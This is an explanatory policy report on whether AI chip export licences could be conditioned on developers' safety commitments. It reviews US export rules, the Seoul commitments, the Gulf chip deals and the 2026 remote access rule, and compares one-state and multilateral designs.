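# Tying AI chip export licences to safety commitments: one state acting alone or several together

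## What does it mean to tie a chip export licence to a safety commitment?

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer, and it can carry conditions. A safety commitment is a promise about how someone will develop, test or release AI models so that the models do not cause serious harm. Tying the two together means supplying advanced chips only if the buyer, or someone responsible for the buyer, makes such a promise, and cutting off the supply if they break it. Governments have so far done little of this. Most of the conditions they attach to chip exports concern where the chips go, who can access them and who invests where. Export law is older than AI companies' safety commitments, and the two have developed largely separately.

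### Chips and training

AI chips are processors that perform many simple arithmetic operations at once. Training a model means repeatedly running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that developers usually spread a training run across many chips.

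"Many" here means tens of thousands of chips. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses these exports, announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The next administration moved to rescind the rule. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a round figure, for illustration), it would need about 8,000 years for a training run of that size. Thirty thousand such chips would need about three months. A developer with three hundred can do useful work, but would need about 26 years for the same run.

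In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) notes that using a trained model to answer queries may in some cases require fewer of the best chips than training does. A condition on large clusters therefore most affects those who want to train at the frontier, where most safety commitments also apply. The chip supply also depends on a few countries. Besides the United States, CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as holding important positions in it.

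### How a licence works

Tarn, a hypothetical company in a country that makes no advanced chips, wants to buy 30,000 of them from an American designer to train its own model.

Whether a foreign buyer needs a US licence depends on the chip, the destination and who owns the buyer. The law-firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) advises exporters to look for customers with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever those customers operate. If Tarn's order needs a licence, the seller normally files the application, which describes the chips, their intended use and the parties.

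BIS's *Part 750*, the rules for handling licence applications, sets the timetable. Within nine days BIS must approve the application, give notice that it intends to refuse, send it back or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have thirty days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Disagreements can go through three interagency bodies and finally to the President. The whole process has a limit of ninety days, but the clock stops while BIS verifies the buyer's identity and while the applicant considers conditions that BIS proposes. It can also stop while the State Department seeks an assurance from the buyer's government about how the goods will be used, or while Washington consults other governments under an arrangement that requires it. US procedure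 therefore already provides for government assurances and consultation among supplier governments, though these provisions were not written with AI safety in mind.

When BIS refuses a licence, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would lead it to reconsider, and the applicant has twenty days to respond. An official could, in principle, ask for a safety commitment at this stage.

If BIS approves the licence, it covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and conditions can narrow it further. One condition might be regular reports on where the chips are and who uses them. The seller must tell Tarn about the conditions that apply to Tarn. A false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day it was issued.

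BIS can also revoke any licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It explained in an older notice amending its *Export Administration Regulations* that it may do so even when nobody has broken a rule, if the United States develops a foreign-policy interest in stopping the sale. Tarn could therefore lose its licence even if it keeps its promise, as well as for breaking it. Revocation works best on chips that have not yet shipped, since those already in Tarn's data centres keep running. To address this, CNAS proposed in 2024 an "operating licence" inside the hardware that would stop a chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its key.

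### The Seoul commitments

The best-known example of a safety commitment, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, has no connection to chip exports. The British and South Korean governments arranged the commitments, and sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its most capable models before release and, where appropriate, during training. Each also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents). They also agreed to publish a safety framework showing all this by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

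Seven of the sixteen original signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* were not American: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit. This brought the total to twenty signatories, nine of them from outside the United States.

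By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They included nine of the eleven American signatories but only three of the nine others: Cohere, G42 and Naver. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes no framework from Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute or any of the three Chinese firms, while Samsung had published one for AI on its devices. The difference matters because an American export licence could reach only the foreign developers. G42 had some reason to look responsible to an American audience, because it had a large deal with Microsoft that the US government had approved. The Technology Innovation Institute, the other Emirati signatory, may have had less reason, but two firms are too few to support a general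 conclusion.

The frameworks differ a good deal in substance. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve and capability thresholds in nine. G42's framework has both and names biological threats and cyberattacks as dangers. Cohere's has neither and deals mainly with risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

Since then, some of the stronger promises have weakened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line, in some cases because a competitor might not pause. It also found that Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu's present name) still had not published a framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk,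 and reports Mistral's reply that the index penalises developers who publish their weights. These are fair reasons to treat the index's grades with caution, but they cast less doubt on its record of what each company has published.

Companies keep making new pledges. At the Delhi summit of February 2026, companies promised to share usage statistics and test models in more languages, according to the Hindustan Times' *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI* (2026), but these promises have little to do with severe harm. The accord that six American chief executives and presidents signed at the White House in September is closer to the Seoul commitments, since it provides for internal controls and outside auditors. But it creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges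 from major frontier model developers* reports that several large developers agreed to ten further principles in December. A company that abandons any of these pledges risks its reputation, and under a licence condition it would also risk its supply of chips.

### Safety commitments and security conditions

The word "safety" also appears in export rules, usually with a different meaning. BIS promised in January 2025 that buyers who accepted "safety and security mitigations" would get large clusters, but the conditions it then described were about guarding stored models and preventing chip diversion. These are security conditions, which are requirements meant to stop chips, computing power or model weights from reaching people who are barred from having them.

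The Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks nobody can bring below a threshold is a safety commitment. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, written for the January 2025 rule, set a security condition. A data-centre operator seeking standing permission to receive chips needed a track record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. Tarn could fully satisfy that condition with guards, vetted staff and encrypted storage, and still train a model that guides an amateur through making a pathogen. It could also test its models carefully but rent its spare chips to a company that the United States has barred.

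Safety commitments and export controls overlap on the security of model weights. A thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the Seoul signatories also promised to invest in protecting theirs, and eleven of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed cover weight security. Voluntary promises have done badly in this area. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier pledges in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing weights. An export authority has its own reasons to require weight security, so this is the easiest part of a safety framework to put into a licence. Requiring companies to test a model for dangerous abilities, or to hold it back, would be a larger step.

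It also matters who makes the promise. The Seoul signatories are developers, who decide how to train and test their models and can make promises about that. A data centre's operator can promise to secure the building and screen its customers, but may know little about what a customer is training. A government can promise to supervise both. The US programme for foreign data centres included a government promise from its start in 2024, when the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). If Tarn owns its data centre, it can make both the developer's and the operator's promises, but if it rents, the party to the licence is probably someone else.

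### Three designs

Someone has to decide what Tarn must promise, whether Tarn has kept its promise, and what happens if it has not. In a one-state design, a single supplier state makes all three decisions. In a supplier-group design, several states that control parts of the chip supply chain set the same conditions for every buyer. In a reciprocal agreement, both the states that supply chips and the states that receive them accept safety obligations.

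| Design | Who sets the standard | Who judges compliance | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-state | The supplier state | The supplier state | The supplier state, by refusing or revoking licences |
| Supplier-group | The supplier states together | Each member, or a procedure they share | All members, by refusing supply |
| Reciprocal agreement | Suppliers and recipients together | A body or procedure that both sides accept | The parties, against a supplier as well as a recipient |

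The Seoul text suggests that the rows differ in which government influences a developer's thresholds. Under that text, developers take advice on their thresholds, where appropriate, from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. For Tarn, that is its own government. In a one-state design, the final decision belongs to officials in another country, who answer to other voters and have interests besides safety.

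### Participation, compliance and effectiveness

All three designs use issue linkage, which means making what a party gets on one issue depend on what it does on another. Tarn wants chips and the supplier wants careful testing, so the supplier makes access to chips depend on testing. Winter-Levy describes a similar "strategy of leverage" in American debates, whose supporters, some of whom want international safety standards, would use AI exports to extract concessions. He contrasts them with a camp that would keep the technology within a small group of allies, partly because they fear that more competitors at the frontier will mean more corner-cutting. A third camp would sell widely, and warns that shutting countries out could end their cooperation on safety.

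Whether linkage works can mean three things. Participation is whether Tarn accepts the conditions. It might refuse and turn to outside supply, meaning chips or computing power from sources the conditions do not bind. Compliance is whether Tarn, having accepted, does what it promised. Effectiveness is whether Tarn behaves differently because of the conditions. If Tarn promises and carries out a month of testing that it had already planned, it complies, but the condition has not changed its behaviour.

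The question, then, is whether one supplier state can obtain reliable compliance with safety commitments by controlling access to chips, or whether the promises hold better under an agreement among several states. The three measures need not agree on the answer. Suppose that we count only the months Tarn spends testing its model before release. With probability *p* it accepts the conditions and tests for *a* months. Otherwise it refuses, buys elsewhere and tests for *r* months. With no conditions it would have tested for *b* months. The expected effect of the conditions is

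*p*(*a* − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(*r* − *b*).

Let *b* be one month and *r* zero, because if Tarn refuses and loses time finding other chips, it skips the testing. A single state demands four months of testing. Tarn has a 40 per cent chance of accepting, and if it accepts, it tests for three months. A group of suppliers demands only three months, because its members had to compromise. Tarn now has fewer alternative suppliers and an 80 per cent chance of accepting, and if it accepts, it tests for two months. The single state does better on compliance, with 75 per cent of the promised testing done against 67 per cent for the group. The group does much better on participation, and it is also more effective, with an expected gain of 0.6 months against 0.2.

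These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If Tarn were 70 per cent likely to accept the single state's stricter terms, those terms would gain 1.1 months, more than the compromise.

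## What conditions have governments attached to AI chip exports so far?

The United States has set nearly all the conditions on record. Since 2024, US officials have asked buyers to guard their buildings, screen their customers, report on their chips and invest in the United States. They have also pressed two Emirati firms to become American companies. No published US chip rule has required a buyer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to withhold one. The closest to this is a private agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and neither company has published the full text.

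### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

In September 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme to foreign data centres. The programme dated from 2007 and had served trusted civilian buyers in China and India. After one long review, an operator could receive chips under a standing permission instead of waiting for a licence for each order. It had to provide an assurance from its government, give BIS details of its customers and security, and let US officials inspect the site. An operator that broke the terms could lose the permission.

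The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended this approach to most of the world. BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred. All other countries, including the Gulf states and most of Southeast Asia, faced a national cap on computing power.

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP, a score it assigns to each chip. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers. Each multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the rate is doubled to count the multiplication and the addition separately. Counted this way, Nvidia's H100, the usual training chip of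 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832.

A country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP in total through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If its government signed a security arrangement with Washington, the cap doubled. A customer could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, roughly 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

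Larger buyers had to meet further conditions. A company with headquarters in the United States or an allied country could become a validated operator and build data centres in most places, provided that it kept no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company from the middle group could get its own larger allowance, set country by country, if it met BIS's security standards. Those who accepted the terms were also to get access to the most advanced American models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

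The rule came closer than any other US chip rule to regulating models themselves, because it controlled exports of the largest closed models' weights. But BIS controlled who received the weights, and whether a model needed a licence did not depend on its dangerous abilities. A company could avoid the control by publishing its weights, which would be a worse outcome if the model were dangerous.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and several allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* explains that the older licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents remained in force after the announcement.

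BIS promised a replacement, but in July 2026 its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the administration no longer planned one and would write other rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The formal rescission, which came only in November 2026, removed the country groups, the control on model weights and, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the validated end-user authorisation for data centres. So the United States no longer has a general scheme under which a foreign data centre can qualify for chips by meeting a published security standard.

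### Deals with the Gulf

While it introduced and withdrew general rules, the US government also negotiated case by case, and G42 was involved from the start. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement they had developed with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft described it as a binding commitment to develop and deploy AI in a secure, trusted and responsible way. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft said it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke the agreement.

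G42's promise of "responsible development" could count as a safety commitment in this report's sense, but G42 made it to Microsoft, which would have had to enforce it against a company it partly owned and hoped to sell to. When the US government licensed chips for a Microsoft data centre in the Emirates later that year, the terms reported in the press were about access. Microsoft had to keep out staff from arms-embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist.

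In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two Gulf companies, G42 and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund's Humain, to buy chips directly. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. National Law Review estimates that a B300 processor has a TPP of 54,000, so if each GB300 counts as one B300, each company's allowance was about 1.9 billion TPP. That is more than double what the Diffusion Rule would have let a whole country in the middle group import by default. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish them.

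Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* reports that the Emirati approvals also depended on a commitment by the UAE to match its domestic build-out with investment in American AI infrastructure. Saudi Arabia raised its general pledge to invest in the United States to almost $1 trillion in the week that Humain got its licence.

BIS went further in July 2026, allowing Emirati government agencies and a published list of companies to receive advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the companies as G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American firms: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can ask to join the list. BIS decides each request on American national-security and foreign-policy interests,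 including the applicant's record of complying with export rules.

G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to become US companies. If they miss the date, they must apply for approval like anyone else. The condition is unusual because it would change who owns or governs the buyer but sets no requirements for how the buyer builds AI. The reasons BIS gave for the rule also had little to do with model safety. It cited a military partnership, Emirati help in a recent operation, large investments in the United States, and the UAE's own export-control system.

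The rule also gives BIS fewer chances to impose conditions. BIS expects about fifty fewer licence applications a year across all the goods affected. An approved company no longer has to apply for a licence for each new shipment of chips. If the US government later wanted a promise about model testing, it would have to threaten to take the company off the approved list.

### Selling to China for a share of the proceeds

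The main condition the US set on chip sales to China was a share of the revenue. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25 per cent. A revenue share places no requirements on the buyer, though it may raise the price, and it gives the government a reason to approve sales.

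The H200 rule that followed in January 2026 was more detailed. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse such exports to China and Macau. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it would consider each case on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify, the second only just. The seller then had to certify several things:

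- American customers would not wait longer for chips because of the sale, and the order would not take factory capacity from them.
- Total shipments of that chip to China and Macau would not exceed half of what the seller had shipped for use in the United States.
- The buyer had adequate physical security and would screen its customers, so that barred parties could not use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory would test the chips before they left the country.

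The seller also had to list any remote users from eight countries, among them China, Russia and Iran.

The first two certifications protect American buyers' access to chips. The others are security conditions, the last of which requires testing by a laboratory that is headquartered in the United States, has no financial interest in the parties, and has the expertise to check the seller's technical claims. A regulator who wanted outside testing of AI models would need evaluators with much the same qualifications. BIS wanted the laboratory only to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the application stated, which it could do by testing a sample from each batch.

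The relaxation covered only exports from the United States, so Nvidia's chips, which are made in Taiwan, had to pass through the country on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government imposed the 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips entered. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200 for a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, still faced a presumption of refusal. It was also unclear whether Beijing would let its companies buy on these terms.

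### The remote access rule

In March 2026 the administration was considering a broader rule for the rest of the world. A draft, which it did not adopt, would have scaled the conditions to the size of the installation, with a light review for small orders and assurances from the buyer's government for very large ones. In November BIS issued a different rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on the 19th. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", the administration's new name for the technology, but its stated purpose is unrelated to the risks usually associated with that phrase.

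Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could often rent them. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of importers as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers, and that some chips probably went on to China. To see how the rule works, suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical company from the previous section, is Malaysian and that the 30,000 chips it wants are H100s.

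BIS now requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia, as it does for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), officials will judge each application partly on how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its authorities work with BIS. Tarn's chances therefore depend partly on its government. If Tarn had an American parent, it would not need this licence, but its supplier would have to send BIS a monthly report.

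In the Emirates, most buyers also need a licence, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will presume approval. Companies on the July list still do not need one. In France, Tarn would not need a licence at this step.

Wherever the data centre is, a chip seller needs a licence if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or another country under an arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The threshold would affect Tarn if it rented 800 of its 30,000 chips to a Chinese developer, but not if it kept them all for itself.

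At the speed assumed in the previous section, 757 H100s would need about ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold lets Chinese companies do modest work but keeps any one site from training a frontier model for them. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that work as a single pool. BIS also counts indirect use, such as when a Singaporean customer trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. The control doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, as National Law Review points out, because chips installed there have never been exported.

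BIS also now reads a 2023 rule as requiring a licence when a company from one of these countries uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A centre with 400 H100s that rents 300 to a Chinese firm is over this limit, though far below 12 million TPP. A centre with 10,000 H100s that rents out 800 exceeds 12 million TPP but is well under half. BIS says the 2023 rule always had this meaning, so it has invited companies that read it differently to report themselves.

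The seller has to obtain the data centre's own records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This makes the seller an enforcer of the condition. Nvidia would have to ask Tarn who its customers are, and would risk a violation if it shipped without an answer.

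If Tarn begins to rent out capacity above the threshold two years after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires a licence. Data centres that already served such customers on a large scale had ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the law allows BIS to license computing as a service.

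Legal 500 reports that BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may penalise their countries with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export-control status. It also reports that the foreign companies involved could face the Entity List or a temporary ban on supplies. BIS is using chips to press other governments to police their own companies. It could threaten the same penalties over AI safety, but for now it has attached them to diversion.

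### The terms side by side

| Measure | Who promises | What they promise | How anyone checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, April 2024 | G42 and Microsoft, with both governments consulted | Security, fewer Chinese ties, "responsible" AI development | Mainly Microsoft; full terms private | Financial penalties through arbitration |
| Data-centre validated end-user programme, September 2024 (ended November 2026) | Operator and its government | Secure sites, screened customers | BIS review, inspections, records | Loss of standing permission |
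| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Operators; governments that wanted higher caps | Security standards, limits on where computing power goes | Vetting and reports to BIS | Loss of status or licences |
| H20 revenue share, August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | 15% of revenue from China | Payment | No licence |
| G42 and Humain licences, November 2025 | The two companies; the UAE on investment | Security, reporting, matching investment | Reports to the Commerce Department | Revocation |
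| H200 rule, January 2026 | Seller, partly on the buyer's behalf | Supply for US customers first, volume cap, customer screening; 25% paid separately as a tariff | Certificates, chip laboratory, BIS checks | Presumption of refusal; void licence if the seller lies |
| Draft rule, March 2026 (not adopted) | Buyers; governments for the largest orders | More conditions for larger installations | Review that grew with size | Refusal |
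| UAE rule, July 2026 | Approved companies | Compliance with export rules; US status for G42 and Core42 by April 2027 | BIS review and an officer in the country | Removal from the list |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Sellers and data centres | No large-scale computing for companies from barred countries without a licence | Customer records, monthly reports | Loss of supply, Entity List, measures against the country |

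### Does any condition govern how models are built or released?

Many of the promises in the table concern chips, buildings, customers and money, but only the Microsoft–G42 agreement mentions responsible development. Its terms are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it requires G42 to do anything specific, such as testing a model before release.

One exemption in the remote access rule depends on what an AI system is for. A data centre may provide any amount of computing power to a Chinese company for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks products or videos for users, as long as someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption doesn't apply if the system generates text, images or software. BIS can therefore write conditions that distinguish between kinds of AI, but this one is based on function, so careful testing doesn't make a text model eligible.

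Older weapons controls come closer to the harms that safety commitments address. US rules forbid supplying goods to anyone known to be making chemical or biological weapons, and they still apply to approved buyers in the Emirates. But these rules depend on what the buyer intends to do. If Tarn released a general-purpose chatbot without testing it, and the chatbot turned out to be good at designing pathogens, Tarn could cause the same harm without ever intending to make weapons.

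G42 is the best case to check for an unpublished safety condition, because it has both a licence and a published safety framework. It promised the framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, a month after its deal with Microsoft, and published it in early 2025, before it received the licence in November. This timing is consistent with G42 hoping that a good safety record would help it get chips, but it doesn't show that the US government required one. The Commerce Department's announcement of the licence mentioned security and reporting, and BIS's July 2026 rule lists G42 as an approved buyer without referring to the framework. An unpublished safety condition is still possible, because US law keeps licence applications confidential.

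Humain's approval makes such a clause less likely. Humain never signed the Seoul commitments, yet it received permission for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day, and the department described the security and reporting requirements as common to both companies. If G42's framework was a condition of its licence, the department held G42 to a stricter standard than its Saudi rival without saying so. The list of approved American companies in the Emirates does not match which companies made safety commitments either. Apple and Oracle are on the list, though neither signed at Seoul. Anthropic signed and published a framework but is not on the list, though it may never have asked to be.

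## Which AI developers can a licence condition reach?

A US developer that trains its models in the United States needs no export licence for its chips, so BIS has no licence to attach a condition to. This excludes many of the leading developers, since eleven of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments are American. A condition binds a foreign company most firmly when it buys chips for its own data centre, but only if US rules require a licence for the country where the data centre is located.

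### Four cases

Suppose that Tarn, the hypothetical foreign developer, has an American competitor called Alder, and that Alder also wants 30,000 chips.

Alder first plans to install the chips in Ohio. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an export as sending an item out of the country or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. Alder's purchase involves neither, because although the chips probably come from a factory in Taiwan, bringing them into the United States is an import. BIS also regulates transfers within a country, but according to National Law Review, its rules define these as taking place within a foreign country. Alder therefore needs no export licence for the Ohio chips, and BIS has none to revoke if Alder skips its safety tests.

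If Alder builds its data centre abroad, the chips leave the country, so BIS could set conditions, though at present it mostly chooses not to. American-owned sites in Malaysia and the four other countries that BIS considers high-risk are exempt from the new country licence, and eight American firms have standing approval in the Emirates. Chips going to Saudi Arabia, however, still needed US approval after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

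A Saudi site would therefore give BIS a limited way to impose conditions on Alder. If the condition covered only models trained on the exported chips, Alder could train in Ohio and use the Saudi chips to answer customers' queries. To prevent this, BIS would have to cover every model that runs on those chips, wherever Alder trained it. Alder would then have to test the model or give up the site, and its choice would depend on how much it needed foreign electricity and money.

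Tarn is in a weaker position when it buys chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, lets the Commerce Department put conditions on foreign persons as well as American ones. If Tarn is Malaysian, its supplier needs a licence, and BIS could require testing of Tarn's models as a condition of that licence. If Tarn is French, its supplier usually needs no licence, so BIS has nothing to attach the condition to.

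Few of the nine foreign Seoul signatories are in the Malaysian position. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored or added licence requirements for certain groups of countries, and Cohere, Mistral, Naver and Samsung are based outside those groups. G42 is an approved buyer in the Emirates, at least until its deadline in April 2027. The Technology Innovation Institute may still need a licence, unless it counts as an Emirati government agency. The three Chinese developers do need licences, but the controls on China are mainly meant to keep the best chips away from them, and a promise to test models would not remove the military reasons for that.

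BIS could change this with a worldwide licence requirement like the Diffusion Rule's. It could also act more selectively, because the Act lets it notify a single company that it needs a licence. For example, BIS could tell Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell to one French buyer, without extending the requirement to the rest of France.

The November rule also keeps a condition attached to chips after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the seller must warn the buyer that the buyer will need BIS's authorisation if it later starts serving barred companies on a large scale. A safety condition could work the same way, with the licence requiring fresh authorisation for large training runs without agreed tests. Tarn would then break the rules if it went ahead with such a run without asking.

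Tarn might also rent computing power in Singapore, in which case the licence would concern the data centre's operator and the operator's supplier. BIS could then require the operator to write safety terms into its rental contracts. The November rule already applies beyond the first customer, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but only where there are links to restricted countries, and Tarn has none.

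If Tarn rents chips in Virginia, they have never left the United States, so no export condition applies. Tarn could train a frontier model on 30,000 rented chips without anyone needing a licence. American cloud companies would then be a source of outside supply within the supplier state. A safety condition on exported chips alone would push both careful and careless developers towards American data centres. That might suit Washington for other reasons, but it would leave the models untested. To close this gap, the United States would need a law covering domestic cloud companies.

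### What the Export Control Reform Act allows

The Act lets the Commerce Department impose licence conditions, suspend or revoke licences, demand information and inspect goods. It does not list the subjects a condition may cover. The limits come mainly from the Act's statement of policy, under which officials may use these powers "only in furtherance of" the objectives it sets out (U.S. Code).

Model safety best fits the objectives of controlling items for use in the spread of weapons of mass destruction and in attacks on critical infrastructure. A condition that required Tarn to test whether its model could help with pathogens or cyberattacks would address the same harms. But the Act's wording concerns what the buyer uses the item for, and for infrastructure it refers to activities "undertaken specifically to cause" the disruption. Tarn would use its chips to train a chatbot, and any help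 the chatbot gave an attacker would be unintended.

The Act also allows controls on the broader ground of carrying out US foreign policy, and mentions human rights and democracy as examples. A President who declared the careful development of AI abroad to be a foreign-policy aim could probably rely on this ground, even for dangers unrelated to weapons, such as losing control of a model. The Act would still require officials to consider the effect on the US economy and technological leadership, and to use controls only as far as necessary.

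An agreement with other states would provide the clearest legal basis, because the Act expressly permits controls that carry out international obligations. The Act also describes multilateral controls as the most effective, and unilateral controls as generally less effective for items that buyers can easily get elsewhere. These statements do not stop BIS from acting alone, and advanced chips are not easy to get elsewhere. But if the United States had signed a treaty that required chip buyers to test their models, BIS could cite the treaty and would not have to argue that testing served some other purpose.

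The Act may offer a way to reach Alder in Ohio. It requires Americans, wherever they are, to get a licence for activities that may support the making of biological or chemical weapons, even if no item crosses a border. An official could argue that releasing a model that teaches people to design pathogens is such an activity. But Congress seems to have had in mind people who help weapons makers, so this argument would stretch the law a long way. It also would not cover other kinds of harm.

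Renting out computing power is a service, but the Act gives the government control only over items and over Americans' work on weapons or for foreign military, security or intelligence services. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules. BIS also did not consider it an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code.

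WilmerHale therefore reads the November rule as apparently expanding BIS's authority. The firm adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology through the cloud, apparently because it thought the law needed to change. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale also notes that the rule requires some data centres to obtain licences within ninety days without specifying which existing prohibition those licences would lift.

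*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", and most of it still applies to hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship chips to certain data centres, and a data centre needs one to put its chips to a new use. The first requirement looks sound, because shipping a chip abroad is plainly an export. The second is more doubtful, because the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner and only the customer changes. BIS could therefore defend a safety condition in Tarn's purchase licence much more easily than a rule that Tarn must test its models because it rents time on chips that someone else imported years ago. Even the Remote Access Security Act might not cover Tarn, because its country is not an adversary.

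### Controls on the models themselves

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to a domestic developer's models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, which it had launched days before. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company switched both models off for everyone late that evening.

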